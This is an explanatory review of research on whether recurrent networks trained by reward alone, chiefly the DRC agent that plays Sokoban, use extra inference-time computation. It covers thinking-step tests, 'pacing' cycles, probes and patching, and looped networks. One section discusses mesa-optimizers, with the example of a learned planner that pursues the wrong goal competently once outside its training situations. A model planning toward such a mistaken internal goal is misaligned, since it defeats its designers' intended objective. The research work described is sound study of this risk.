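# Whether trained neural networks learn to use extra computation at inference, and how to interpret what they do with it

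## Background: planning without a built-in planner

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and in most designs the number of layers fixes how much computation goes into each answer. A recurrent network, however, carries an internal state from one step to the next, so an operator can run it on the same input for any number of steps. Whether the extra steps help depends on what the network learned in training. Some networks make better decisions when they run longer, although nobody gave them a procedure for using the extra steps.

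Such networks raise two questions. The first is whether a network trained without any search procedure can learn to benefit from more time. The second is whether an observer can describe what it does in that time as an algorithm, most obviously search. Evidence that extra time helps is not yet evidence of how the network uses it. A network might improve with time only because information needs several steps to cross from one side of its input to the other. A network might also compare alternatives within a single pass and gain nothing from a second, so a lack of improvement would not rule out search.

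The main case is a small recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and trained it by reward alone. Other researchers have since trained their own copies and studied their behaviour, internal activity and weights.

### Explicit search and model-free training

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment and collects rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make actions that led to reward more likely. Model-based methods first build a model of the environment that predicts the next state and reward for each possible action, then plan with it. Model-free methods estimate good actions, or the value of situations, directly from experience without building a model.

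MuZero is a clear example of planning that the designers built in. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues gave it three learned functions. The representation function turns past observations into a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value estimate. Monte Carlo tree search uses these functions to grow a tree of imagined continuations from the present position, spending most of its effort on the promising branches. MuZero then samples its real move in proportion to how often the search visited each option. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.

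MuZero is not given the rules of its games and learns a model of them instead, but its search is ordinary hand-written code. An engineer can point to the lines that expand a branch or compare values, and can set how long the search runs. Schrittwieser and colleagues let the Go version search for up to ten seconds per move, against about a tenth of a second in training, and it still matched a search that used a perfect model of the game. In Atari the gains were smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulations. The network also played well there with a single simulation, which means playing its raw move probabilities, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the raw policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training. If that is right, a network can reproduce the results of a search without running one, so good play alone does not show that a network is searching.

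Model-free training supplies neither a model nor a search. The network outputs a probability π for each action and a value estimate v, the total reward it predicts from this point on. In the version Guez and colleagues used, after the network takes action a and receives total reward G from then on, the algorithm shifts the parameters along (G − v) ∇ log π(a). This makes the action more likely in similar situations if G was higher than v, and less likely if it was lower. The rule has no term for future positions, alternatives or plans.

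Several groups had already tried a compromise, using reinforcement learning to train a network whose structure copies a planning algorithm. Guez and colleagues dropped the copied structure too and used standard components. After a billion steps of training on the easiest Sokoban levels, their network solved 99% of the test levels. In the same setting, I2A, which simulates possible futures with a learned model, solved 84%. Two designs that imitate tree search and dynamic programming solved 57% and 56%. However, a high score on these levels is weak evidence of planning, because a large residual network, a standard image-processing design with no memory between moves, reached 96% with about 25 times as many parameters as Guez and colleagues' network.

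Why would reward alone ever produce search? Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, offered an argument from diversity. Suppose an environment has N variants, each of which needs its own policy, and training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can spend the bits on ready-made responses, but must spread those over all N variants. Or it can spend f(x) bits on an algorithm that does x bits of optimizing by itself every time it runs. Each variant then gets

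(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the argument assumes that training favours the x that makes this sum largest. Take f(x) = kx as an illustration. Each added unit of x costs k/N and brings in 1, so ready-made responses win while N is below k and run-time optimization wins once N is above it.

Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and one of them clearly fails in Sokoban, where good heuristics carry over from level to level, so the effective N is smaller than the number of levels. The argument still explains why people looked for learned search in puzzles with a vast number of layouts. Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory to favour learned search, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a computation.

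### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

Sokoban ("warehouse keeper") is a Japanese game from the early 1980s. The player walks around a grid of walls and floor and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved. Even the first push can be a mistake that matters only later, when it leaves the last box with no way through. A player who always makes the push that looks best at the moment will therefore often make the level unsolvable.

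Sokoban is also hard in the formal sense. Joseph Culberson's report *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997) shows how to build a level that imitates a computer with a finite tape, so that the level has a solution exactly when the computer's program accepts its input. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. "Complete" means that every problem in the class translates efficiently into Sokoban. A fast method for solving all Sokoban levels would therefore give a fast method for the whole class, and few researchers expect one to exist. But the theorem is about levels of unlimited size, so it doesn't show that a small board with four boxes is hard.

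The networks play on small boards. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released *boxoban levels*, a large collection of computer-generated puzzles, each on a ten-by-ten grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring of squares is always wall, so the playable area is eight by eight.

| Set | Number of levels | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 training, 100,000 validation, 1,000 test | Direct from the level generator |
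| Medium | 450,000 training, 50,000 validation | A weak network failed the level in ten attempts |
| Hard | 3,332 | A stronger network failed the level in ten attempts |

Guez and colleagues used their own networks to select the medium and hard levels. For the medium set, they used a one-layer network and wiped its memory at every game step. It solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels, and the medium set consists of new levels that it could not solve. For the hard set, they used a full-sized network, trained on a mixture of easy and medium levels until it solved about 85%. The hard levels are therefore hard for networks of this family, but not necessarily for a person or a tree search. Because a network without memory failed on the medium levels, they are a sensible place to look for a benefit from computation that builds up over several steps.

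The rewards are 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off. Each step also carries a small penalty, so taking extra steps lowers the total reward. The penalty is 0.01 in Guez and colleagues' description, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used 0.1 when they trained their copy. An attempt ends after 120 steps.

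### The DRC network

Guez and colleagues named their design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM ("long short-term memory") is a recurrent unit that uses learned gates to control what it keeps in memory. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that uses convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position of an image. Its memory is laid out like the image. DRC(D,N) has D ConvLSTM layers and runs through them N times per game step. Each run through the layers is called a tick, so DRC(3,3) has three layers and performs three ticks per game step.

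1. An encoder, made of a few convolutional layers, turns the picture of the board into an array with 32 numbers for every square.
2. The first ConvLSTM layer reads this array, its own state from the previous tick and the third layer's output from the previous tick. It then updates its state.
3. The second layer does the same, reading the new output of the first, and the third layer reads the new output of the second. That completes one tick.
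4. The network makes two more ticks, with the same weights and the same encoded board.
5. A small fully connected network reads the third layer's output and produces the probabilities of the possible moves and the value estimate. The game carries out a move, and the state of all three layers passes on to the next game step.

Each layer's state has two parts, a cell state that serves as memory and a hidden state that the other layers can read. At every square the update is

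new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × new content

hidden state = output gate × tanh(new cell state)

where each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes afresh at every tick. The forget gate sets how much old memory survives, the input gate how much new content enters, and the output gate how much of the result the rest of the network can read. Both parts keep the shape of the board, so the 32 numbers stored for the square in the third row and fourth column stay at that position throughout. This layout turned out to matter a good deal. When Guez and colleagues swapped the ConvLSTM layers for ordinary LSTMs, which have no such layout, the share of unfiltered levels solved fell from 99% to 74%.

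The network runs its three layers for three ticks per game step, which makes nine layer applications, not counting the encoder and the output stage. In a thinking step, the network receives the same position again and its chosen move has no effect. Six thinking steps before the first real move add 54 layer applications, raising the total before that move from nine to 63.

The kernels in these layers are three squares by three, so each layer application can move information only one square in any direction, and each game step can move it nine. As a shortcut, the network also takes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds a summary back to every square at the next tick, but this summary can hardly describe a winding route. With this architecture, extra time might help whatever algorithm the network has learned, simply because long routes may take more than one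 game step to work out.

Later findings come from different copies of this design. The original network received the board as an 80-by-80-pixel image and had about two million parameters. Taufeeque and colleagues' copy has 1.29 million parameters and receives one pixel per square. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained theirs for 250 million game steps on a symbolic version of the eight-by-eight board. Agreement between the copies is stronger evidence than a result from any one of them, because it shows that a finding does not depend on a single training run.

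Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, testing their network without examining its internals. They named three things that a planner should do: generalize to new situations, learn from little data, and make good use of extra time. DRC(3,3) did well on all three. It was trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 18.5% for the smaller DRC(1,1). When it was trained on just 10,000 levels, the gap between its training and test performance was 6.5%, compared with 33.5% for DRC(1,1). It also solved more levels when it had time to run before its first move. Bush and colleagues objected that another mechanism, such as a set of complex learned heuristics, might produce all of this behaviour without planning. The objection seems right, and answering it requires tools for examining a network's internals.

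### Tools and terms

An *activation* is a value that a network computes at some internal point for a given input, such as one of the 32 numbers that a DRC layer holds for a square. A *channel* is the set of numbers at the same position in every square's list of 32, which together form a map of the board. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found channels in which mainly the target squares stand out.

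A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained to read a chosen concept from a network's activations. For example, a probe for the number of empty targets has one learned set of weights for each possible number. It scores each number by taking a weighted sum of the activations, then picks the number with the highest score. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but researchers have to intervene in the network's computation to show that the network uses it.

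*Ablation* removes a component's contribution to measure its effect, for example by setting a channel to zero and counting how many fewer levels the network solves. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer to substitute the component's average value, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Either way, ablation is imprecise because it removes all the information the component carried.

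*Activation patching* is a finer method that copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If replacing one activation with the corresponding one from "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Copying an activation from a successful run into a failing one tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs it. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the two tests can give different results. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour.

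The blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced the *logit lens* for the language model GPT-2. The lens applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers were skipped. Lincroft and colleagues applied it to layer 20 of one model, at the word "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt, and found that "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. The readings are approximate. Later layers may overwrite what the lens picks up, and information the model uses may never appear among the top words.

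The remaining terms describe what researchers might find with such tools. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions represented inside the network, such as "push the upper box right twice, then down". *Search* means generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing among them. A player searches when he imagines taking a box around either side of a wall and picks the side that leaves the other boxes free. *Look-ahead* means using a representation of future moves to choose the present one, whether or not the network compares alternatives. A chess player who gives up a knight because he has seen the checkmate that follows is looking ahead, even if he considered nothing else. A network could hold a plan without having searched for it. Researchers disagree about how much comparing and evaluating a process must involve to count as search.

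### Why internal planning matters for safety

A network that plans must plan towards some goal, and training does not set that goal directly. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets this definition, since a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without optimizing anything. Training is itself an optimizer, and they call a network it produces a *mesa-optimizer* if the network is also an optimizer. The criterion used in training is the base objective, and the one inside the network is the mesa-objective. The two can agree throughout training and diverge later. In their example, an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. In mazes with blue doors and other objects in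 red, it may steer expertly to the red objects. An agent with only fixed habits could also fail there, but a planner with the wrong goal could pursue it competently in situations that training never covered. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day, and warned that poor interpretability and the lack of a precise definition of "optimizer" would make them hard to recognize. Taufeeque and colleagues argue in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer.

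## Testing whether extra time helps and whether the agent seeks it

A tester can find out whether a network benefits from extra time, without examining its internals, by comparing its performance on the same levels after different amounts of computation. A separate test is needed to tell whether the agent gains extra time through its own moves during ordinary play. In Sokoban, the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, and several experiments offer evidence on whether these detours serve as thinking time.

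### The thinking-step test

1. Freeze the weights, so that the network cannot learn anything during the test.
2. Start a level and show the network the opening position k extra times. The hidden state advances each time, but the game ignores the move that the network outputs.
3. Let the network play normally from there, and record whether it solves the level.
4. Run the same levels with other values of k, including zero, and compare the solve rates.

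The board does not change during the extra steps, so the network receives no new information about the level. In DRC(3,3), the extra steps only add ticks, so six thinking steps and one real step are the same computation as a single game step with 21 ticks.

Solve rates alone hide part of the result. Take an invented case in which a network solves 760 of 1,000 levels with no thinking steps and 805 with six:

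| | Solved with six steps | Failed with six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with no steps | 735 | 25 |
| Failed with no steps | 70 | 170 |

The network gains 70 levels and loses 25, a net gain of 45 levels or 4.5 percentage points. Another network could reach the same net gain by gaining 200 levels and losing 155, which would suggest that the extra steps mostly reshuffle which levels it solves. Some reshuffling is likely even without extra steps. If the tester samples moves from the network's output probabilities, two runs under identical conditions will solve slightly different sets of levels. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so if it caused all 95 changes here, about 47 should be gains, give or take five or so. The actual 70 gains are far outside that range.

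### What extra steps do in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues ran the first version of this test. They tested five networks trained on the unfiltered levels on the same 5,000 medium levels, and forced them to begin each level with up to ten actions that had no effect. The DRC networks solved about 5% more of the levels. A simpler, fully connected LSTM did not improve, so a forced delay does not help every recurrent network. This is a weak control, however, because fully connected LSTMs were much worse at Sokoban to begin with, and extra steps can't help a network that has no useful computation under way.

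Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the test on the copy with 1.29 million parameters. They used all 50,000 medium validation levels and nine settings of k from 0 to 16. The solve rate rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to 81.3% with six, and no larger number did better. They also sorted the levels by what changed between zero and six steps:

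| Outcome with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of all levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| No longer solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher total reward | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same total reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower total reward | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

The improvement is 4.64 percentage points based on this table, or 4.7 based on the rounded solve rates. The paper's text describes the 6.87% as a share of the previously unsolved levels, but it must be a share of all levels, because the categories add up to all of them. With extra time, the network therefore solved about 29% of the levels it had failed before and lost about 3% of those it had solved. That is roughly 3,400 levels gained and 1,100 lost, too large a difference to be due to chance.

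More time is not always better, even on a single level. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also gave the network up to 128 thinking steps on collections of human-made levels. Some levels were larger than the training boards, so they had to replace the network's output stage for those. On most collections, two to four steps helped somewhat and more did not. The network solved one level with 0 to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more, and solved another only with 128.

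The extra steps seem to help mainly by preventing early mistakes. In one medium level, the agent with no thinking steps pushed a box one square to the right and then went back for another, but the first push had already made a third box impossible to place. After six thinking steps, the agent started with the correct box and solved the level. The averages fit this example. On levels that the network solved with six steps but not with none, it placed the first three boxes later than in its failed attempts. The agent therefore takes longer over the first boxes when rushing them would make the level unsolvable, even though thinking steps made it place boxes sooner on average across all levels.

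Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also asked whether harder levels need more thinking. They computed a shortest solution for each level with A\*, a standard search algorithm, and grouped the levels by the smallest number of thinking steps at which the network first solved them. Levels that needed more steps had longer optimal solutions on average. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each number of thinking steps tested gives the network another attempt at the level. Suppose extra time did nothing, and the network had a 90% chance of solving an easy level and a 20% chance of solving a hard one on each attempt. The hard levels would still tend to be first solved at a higher number of steps. Counting the levels gained and lost with extra thinking, separately for short and long solutions, would avoid this problem.

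Their other measure of difficulty, the number of positions A\* examined before finding a solution, was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the network needed. They suggest that the network uses different heuristics from their A\* program. Another possibility is that the network uses thinking time more for tracing long routes than for sorting through many alternatives.

The benefit appears in more than one training run and more than one size of network. Bush and colleagues found it in a copy they trained themselves, and it also appears in DRC(1,1), which has one layer and makes one tick per game step. In DRC(1,1), however, the levels that needed more thinking steps did not have longer solutions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take this as a sign that the small network can plan only a short way ahead.

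### When the benefit appears in training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested saved versions of the network from different points in its training, which lasted two billion game steps. They measured the benefit of extra time as the solve rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of the benefit was present after 70 million game steps, less than 4% of the way through training. It grew a little more until about 200 million, then held steady on the hard levels and slowly shrank on the medium ones. Bush and colleagues found that in their copy of the network, the benefit emerged during training at the same time as the internal plans they could read from its activations.

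Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the effect fades on medium levels because the network's heuristics improve, so that fewer levels need extra thought, and because the agent gets better at taking extra time by itself when a level does need it. A simpler explanation is that the network has fewer failures left to fix. Without thinking steps, it failed about 52% of the medium levels after 100 million steps of training, but only 23% by the end. If extra time let the network solve a constant fraction of the levels it would otherwise fail, the effect in percentage points would fall by more than half over that period. On the hard levels the finished network still fails 57%, so many failures remain that extra time could fix. Reporting the effect as a share of failed levels would help to separate these explanations.

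### Other explanations for the gain

A hidden state that needs time to warm up could produce much the same result. At the start of a level, the network's memory contains nothing about the board, whereas most later moves come from a state that has been updated over many steps. The first few moves might be poor just because the state has not yet reached its usual range of values. If so, any six steps would help, whatever the board showed.

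A tester could check this by showing the network an empty room for six steps before the real level appears. If the full gain remained, it would be due to warm-up, whereas losing it would mean the network must have been working on the level in front of it. An empty room is unlike anything in training and could itself disturb the network's state, so using several different stand-in boards would make the test more convincing. Neither Guez and colleagues nor Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report such a control, which is the most important one missing.

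Some indirect evidence counts against pure warm-up. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that a linear probe decodes longer and more accurate plans from the network after each thinking step, so the state gains information about the particular level. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that mark future moves of the boxes or the agent. To test what the network's memory carries between game steps, they cleared the stored values of those channels at every step, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. The solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and clearing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels does not explain the difference. The network therefore depends on remembering planned moves, but the experiment cleared the channels throughout normal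 play. Clearing them once, right after the thinking steps, would test whether the gain from those steps is stored there.

Distance is another possible explanation, since a long route may take several game steps to trace, but something besides time also limits the length of route the network can hold. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested the network on long zigzag corridors that pose no real puzzle, again with the replaced output stage. It solved them up to a size of 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had. If time were the only limit, enough extra steps should have let it solve the larger ones too.

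A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, a blog post on the same experiments, raised the broader objection that the extra steps might let the network extract more complex features of the current position without any look-ahead or search, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The thinking-step test cannot rule this out, because extra steps would help in either case.

The comparison with a residual network does not settle the question either. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a residual network with more than twice the parameters of their DRC, and it solved 59.4% of the medium levels, while the DRC solved 76.6%. When they compared saved versions of the two networks that did equally well on unfiltered levels, those versions also did about equally well on harder levels. The DRC is better overall, but its advantage is no larger than expected on the levels that should need the most planning.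 The medium levels are also all ones that a network without memory had failed, so they favour networks that accumulate results over several steps. A gain of five points on them does not predict the gain on an unselected sample.

### Pacing

The DRC has no learned halting rule, meaning a separate output that ends the computation when an answer is ready. Its version of Sokoban also has no waiting move, so the agent can only get more computation before its first push by moving around without pushing anything.

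The agent sometimes does this. In one medium level it went down, up, down, up and down again before pushing a box, and then solved the level. When given six thinking steps at the start, it walked directly to the first box and played the same solution. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this *pacing*. They count a cycle whenever the game returns to an earlier state without the agent touching a box, and they merge overlapping cycles. They recorded 13,702 cycles on the medium validation levels. They hypothesize that training encourages pacing because it gives the network time to develop its plan.

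Most cycles start early, when a bad push can do the most damage. The median starting step is 4 and the mean starting step is 8.3, according to a talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

The agent also tends to pace in cycles when its plan is poor. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used a probe that predicts, for every square, the direction in which a box will next leave it. They scored the probe with F1, which combines the share of predicted pushes that happen with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicted. On the hard levels, F1 was 51% at the start of cycles and 68% at steps outside cycles, each taken from a random episode at the same point in time. During cycles, F1 rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37.

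The difference at the start of cycles is large. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%. The comparison steps match the cycle steps in timing but not in plan quality. Comparing plans during cycles with equally poor plans outside them would show whether plans improve unusually fast during pacing or whether pacing just happens while bad plans are getting better.

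Interventions provide stronger evidence. When the network received six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the cycles in the first five moves disappeared. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also intervened just before a cycle began, holding the agent in place for N thinking steps instead of letting it walk in a circle for N steps. In 82% of cases, no new cycle started in the next N steps. On at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it had made after the real cycle, and 30 steps is the median length of a solution on the training levels. In those cases, walking in a circle contributed nothing beyond the extra time. This result also weighs against the warm-up explanation, since many of the cycles start after the network has been running for several steps.

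Another explanation fits nearly all of this evidence. The agent may set off towards one box, change its plan on the way, and turn back. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built a small level with one box and two equally good routes to it. The agent walked three steps to the right, returned to its starting square and went left. This is a cycle by their definition, but it looks like indecision. If most cycles arose this way, plans would still be poor at the start of cycles and change quickly during them. Thinking steps would also still remove the cycles, because the plan would settle before the agent set off.

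Retraining with a waiting move is the best test between the two accounts. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained new networks for 800 million steps with a no-op, an action that leaves everything in place. An ordinary move always carried a penalty of 0.1. They set the no-op penalty to 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 and trained three networks at each value. If the agent circles to gain time, it should switch to no-ops when their penalty is lower, whereas if it circles only because it keeps changing its mind about where to go, the lower penalty should make little difference. The networks used more no-ops as the penalty fell, and these replaced steps spent on cycles, since the total number of steps spent on both stayed roughly constant or fell slightly.

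This supports the hypothesis that training rewards waiting. It is weaker evidence about the original network, because a network trained with a waiting move may have learned to behave differently. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also describe the retrained networks' performance as similar, but their solve rates ranged from 60% to 70%, a spread about twice as large as the full effect of the thinking steps.

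Some cycles are probably accidental, as Garriga-Alonso and colleagues acknowledge. About a quarter of the early cycles remained when the agent was given six thinking steps, and in many cycles the plan improved no faster than it did elsewhere. DRC(1,1) also paces, but thinking steps removed only about 60% of its early cycles. When a level can no longer be solved, the agent often walks in circles until time runs out, so the retraining experiment left out cycles after the last box placement. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31%, against 13% for always answering yes, so the network seems to have no clear internal signal for pacing. The behaviour may follow from an unsettled plan without any separate decision to wait.

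### When reward favours delay

Each step costs the agent 0.1, so it may seem odd that training by reward leaves any pacing in place. A simple calculation shows when waiting can pay. Suppose that a successful attempt takes 30 steps, that a failed one runs to the limit of 120, and that placing individual boxes earns nothing. A success is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 and a failure −12. If the agent solves the level with probability p, its expected total is

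7p − 12(1 − p) = 19p − 12.

A six-step pause reduces the value of a success to 6.4. A failure still costs 12, because the attempt ends at the same limit. If the pause raises the probability of success to q, the expected total is 18.4q − 12. The pause therefore pays when

18.4q > 19p.

For a level with a 70% chance of success, q has to exceed 72.3%, so the pause must add about 2.3 percentage points. On the medium levels, the starting success rate was 76.6%, so the pause would have to add about 2.5 points. Six thinking steps added 4.64. By this calculation, even pausing before every medium level would be worthwhile.

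Training used a different calculation, though. Both Guez and colleagues and Garriga-Alonso and colleagues set a discount factor of 0.97, which means that a reward t steps in the future counts for only 0.97^t of its value. At 30 steps, the reward for finishing a level has lost almost 60% of its weight, and a six-step pause reduces it by another 17%. Repeating the example with this discount raises the price of waiting considerably:

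| Chance of success without a pause | Gain needed, no discount | Gain needed, discount of 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 points | 6.1 points |
| 70% | 2.3 points | 14.3 points |
| 99.3% | 3.2 points | 20.3 points |

The discount matters much more here than the step penalty. With the penalty of 0.01 that Guez and colleagues describe, the 70% level needs a gain of only 0.4 points without discounting but still about 14 points with it.

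The last row is the finished network's solve rate on unfiltered test levels, the kind it trained on. Extra time could raise that rate by at most 0.7 points, so pausing before every level cannot increase reward under either calculation. A pause can increase reward only on levels that the agent would probably fail by acting at once but would often solve with extra time. Such levels exist, since six extra steps let the network solve 29% of the medium levels it had failed. This fits the experiments, in which the agent usually acts quickly and tends to pace when its plan is poor. The agent's greedy play therefore need not be a defect of training. *Pacing Outside the Box* says such play may be "bounded-rational", because solving fewer levels quickly can earn more reward than solving more levels slowly.

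*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) gives a general theory of this trade-off. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard formal model of reinforcement learning, by adding a thought state τ to the world state s. The agent can change τ by taking a thought action, which leaves s unchanged and gives no reward. Each thought action uses up a time step, so all later rewards are multiplied by the discount factor γ. Thinking can help only because the agent may act differently in the new thought state.

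The first result is that an optimal policy never thinks. Suppose a policy takes k thoughts in state s and then acts from thought state τ\*. This is worth γ^k times the value of being in τ\* from the start, so the policy would do better to take the same action immediately.

Thinking can still appear during training, before the policy is optimal. When training improves a policy in state s and thought state τ, it compares the value of each ordinary action with γ·v(s, τ′), where v(s, τ′) is the current policy's expected return after a thought that leads to τ′. It selects the thought only if this product is the largest, so the starting policy must already perform better in τ′ than in τ. If the policy takes several thoughts in a row, each must lead to a better thought state than the last, and thinking ends when the next improvement no longer makes up for the discount. The condition in the Sokoban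 calculation has the same form, plus a penalty for each step of waiting.

In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent in a row of ten squares has to reach a goal at the right end. Under its initial policy, it walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent first thinks, by switching to the thought state that leads it towards the goal, and then walks there. After four rounds, it thinks first only when it is far from the goal and otherwise walks directly. After ten rounds, it no longer thinks.

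The Sokoban training curve has a similar shape. The benefit from extra time appears early, then fades on medium levels but persists on hard ones. This may be because, as the theory describes, training gradually turns the results of thinking into immediate responses, starting with the easier cases. Thinking disappears completely in the ten-square example, but a small network cannot store an immediate response for every Sokoban level, so there is no reason to expect the benefit from extra time to disappear completely in Sokoban.

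Hanna and Corrado's model differs from the DRC playing Sokoban in other ways. The model assumes that no reward is negative, because otherwise an agent might think just to delay a penalty. Sokoban has penalties, but it also penalizes waiting, which removes most of that incentive. The model also treats thinking as a separate action, whereas the DRC computes at every step, including those on which it pushes a box. In the model's terms, pacing would be an ordinary action that serves the same purpose as a thinking action.

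They saw something similar in an experiment where they first trained a network to imitate an agent that wandered between two corners of a small grid, outputting the letter A or B to mark which corner it was heading for. The letters had no effect on the grid. They then rewarded the network for visiting both corners in order, and it learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. A version that could not output letters learned the task much more slowly. It could still learn because two or three moves in one direction were enough to trigger the habit of continuing to that corner. The direction of the moves mattered in this experiment, but in the Sokoban network standing still often worked as well as walking, so the agent gains mostly time from pacing.

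## Running looped networks longer than they were trained

The thinking-step test gives an agent a little more time on puzzles that resemble its training levels. In a more demanding test, researchers train a network only on easy puzzles, then run it on harder ones for more iterations than it ran in training. If accuracy on the hard puzzles rises with the extra iterations, the network has learned an update that stays useful beyond the number of iterations used in training.

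Researchers usually apply this test to looped networks, which use the same block of layers again and again. In symbols,

z(t+1) = f(z(t), x),

where x is the puzzle, z(t) is the hidden state after t iterations and f is the block of layers. A decoder turns the hidden state into an answer. Because f stays the same, a tester can run the loop for any number of iterations and decode an answer after each one. Most of these networks learn from correct solutions, whereas the Sokoban agent learned from reward, and most output a whole solution at once where the agent output one move at a time.

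### Easy-to-hard training and overthinking

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, ran the test on three tasks. In the prefix-sum task, the network reads a string of bits and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the maze task it marks the route between two squares, and in the chess task it finds the best move. They trained the networks on 32-bit strings, 9 by 9 mazes and chess puzzles with low difficulty ratings. The networks did better on longer strings, 13 by 13 mazes and harder chess puzzles when they ran for more iterations than in training.

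Prefix sums show why a harder problem might need only more iterations. Suppose each iteration carries the running count one position further along the string. A 32-bit string then takes 31 iterations and a 44-bit string takes 43, so a network that learned this update on short strings could solve longer ones by running for more iterations.

These networks also got worse if they ran for too long, losing answers they had already reached. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) made two changes to address this *overthinking* in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. In the earlier networks, x entered only at the start, so the network had to preserve the puzzle in its hidden state while also using that state to solve it. Bansal and colleagues fed x back in at every iteration, which they called recall. They also often started training from a state that the network had reached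 after a random number of iterations, so that it could not learn an update that works only at a particular iteration. With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 512-bit strings, and networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes solved 59-by-59 mazes. The Sokoban network also has recall, since it receives the encoded board at every tick.

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, looked for a property that predicts which networks benefit from more iterations. They called a network path independent if it reaches the same final state for a given problem whatever hidden state it starts from. One can test this by running the same problem from several starting states and comparing the results. More path-independent networks also did better on problems harder than those in training.

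A network can pass the easy-to-hard test without having learned a correct algorithm. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson and colleagues (2024) took networks that could solve much larger mazes than those in training and varied other features of the mazes, such as whether they contained loops. The networks failed in several ways. One network seemed to have learned roughly dead-end filling, which blocks every dead end, then the new dead ends this creates, until only the route remains. This method works in a maze of any size that has no loops, but a loop contains no dead end, so filling leaves both ways around it open. Success on larger mazes is therefore good evidence that a network has learned a repeatable procedure, but the procedure may be correct only for mazes that are otherwise like those in training.

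### Learned halting

A network can also learn when to stop. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Alex Graves gave a recurrent network an extra output between 0 and 1 at every iteration. The network stops once these values add up to almost 1, and its answer is the average of its outputs, weighted by the same values. A penalty on the number of iterations discourages it from running longer than it needs to.

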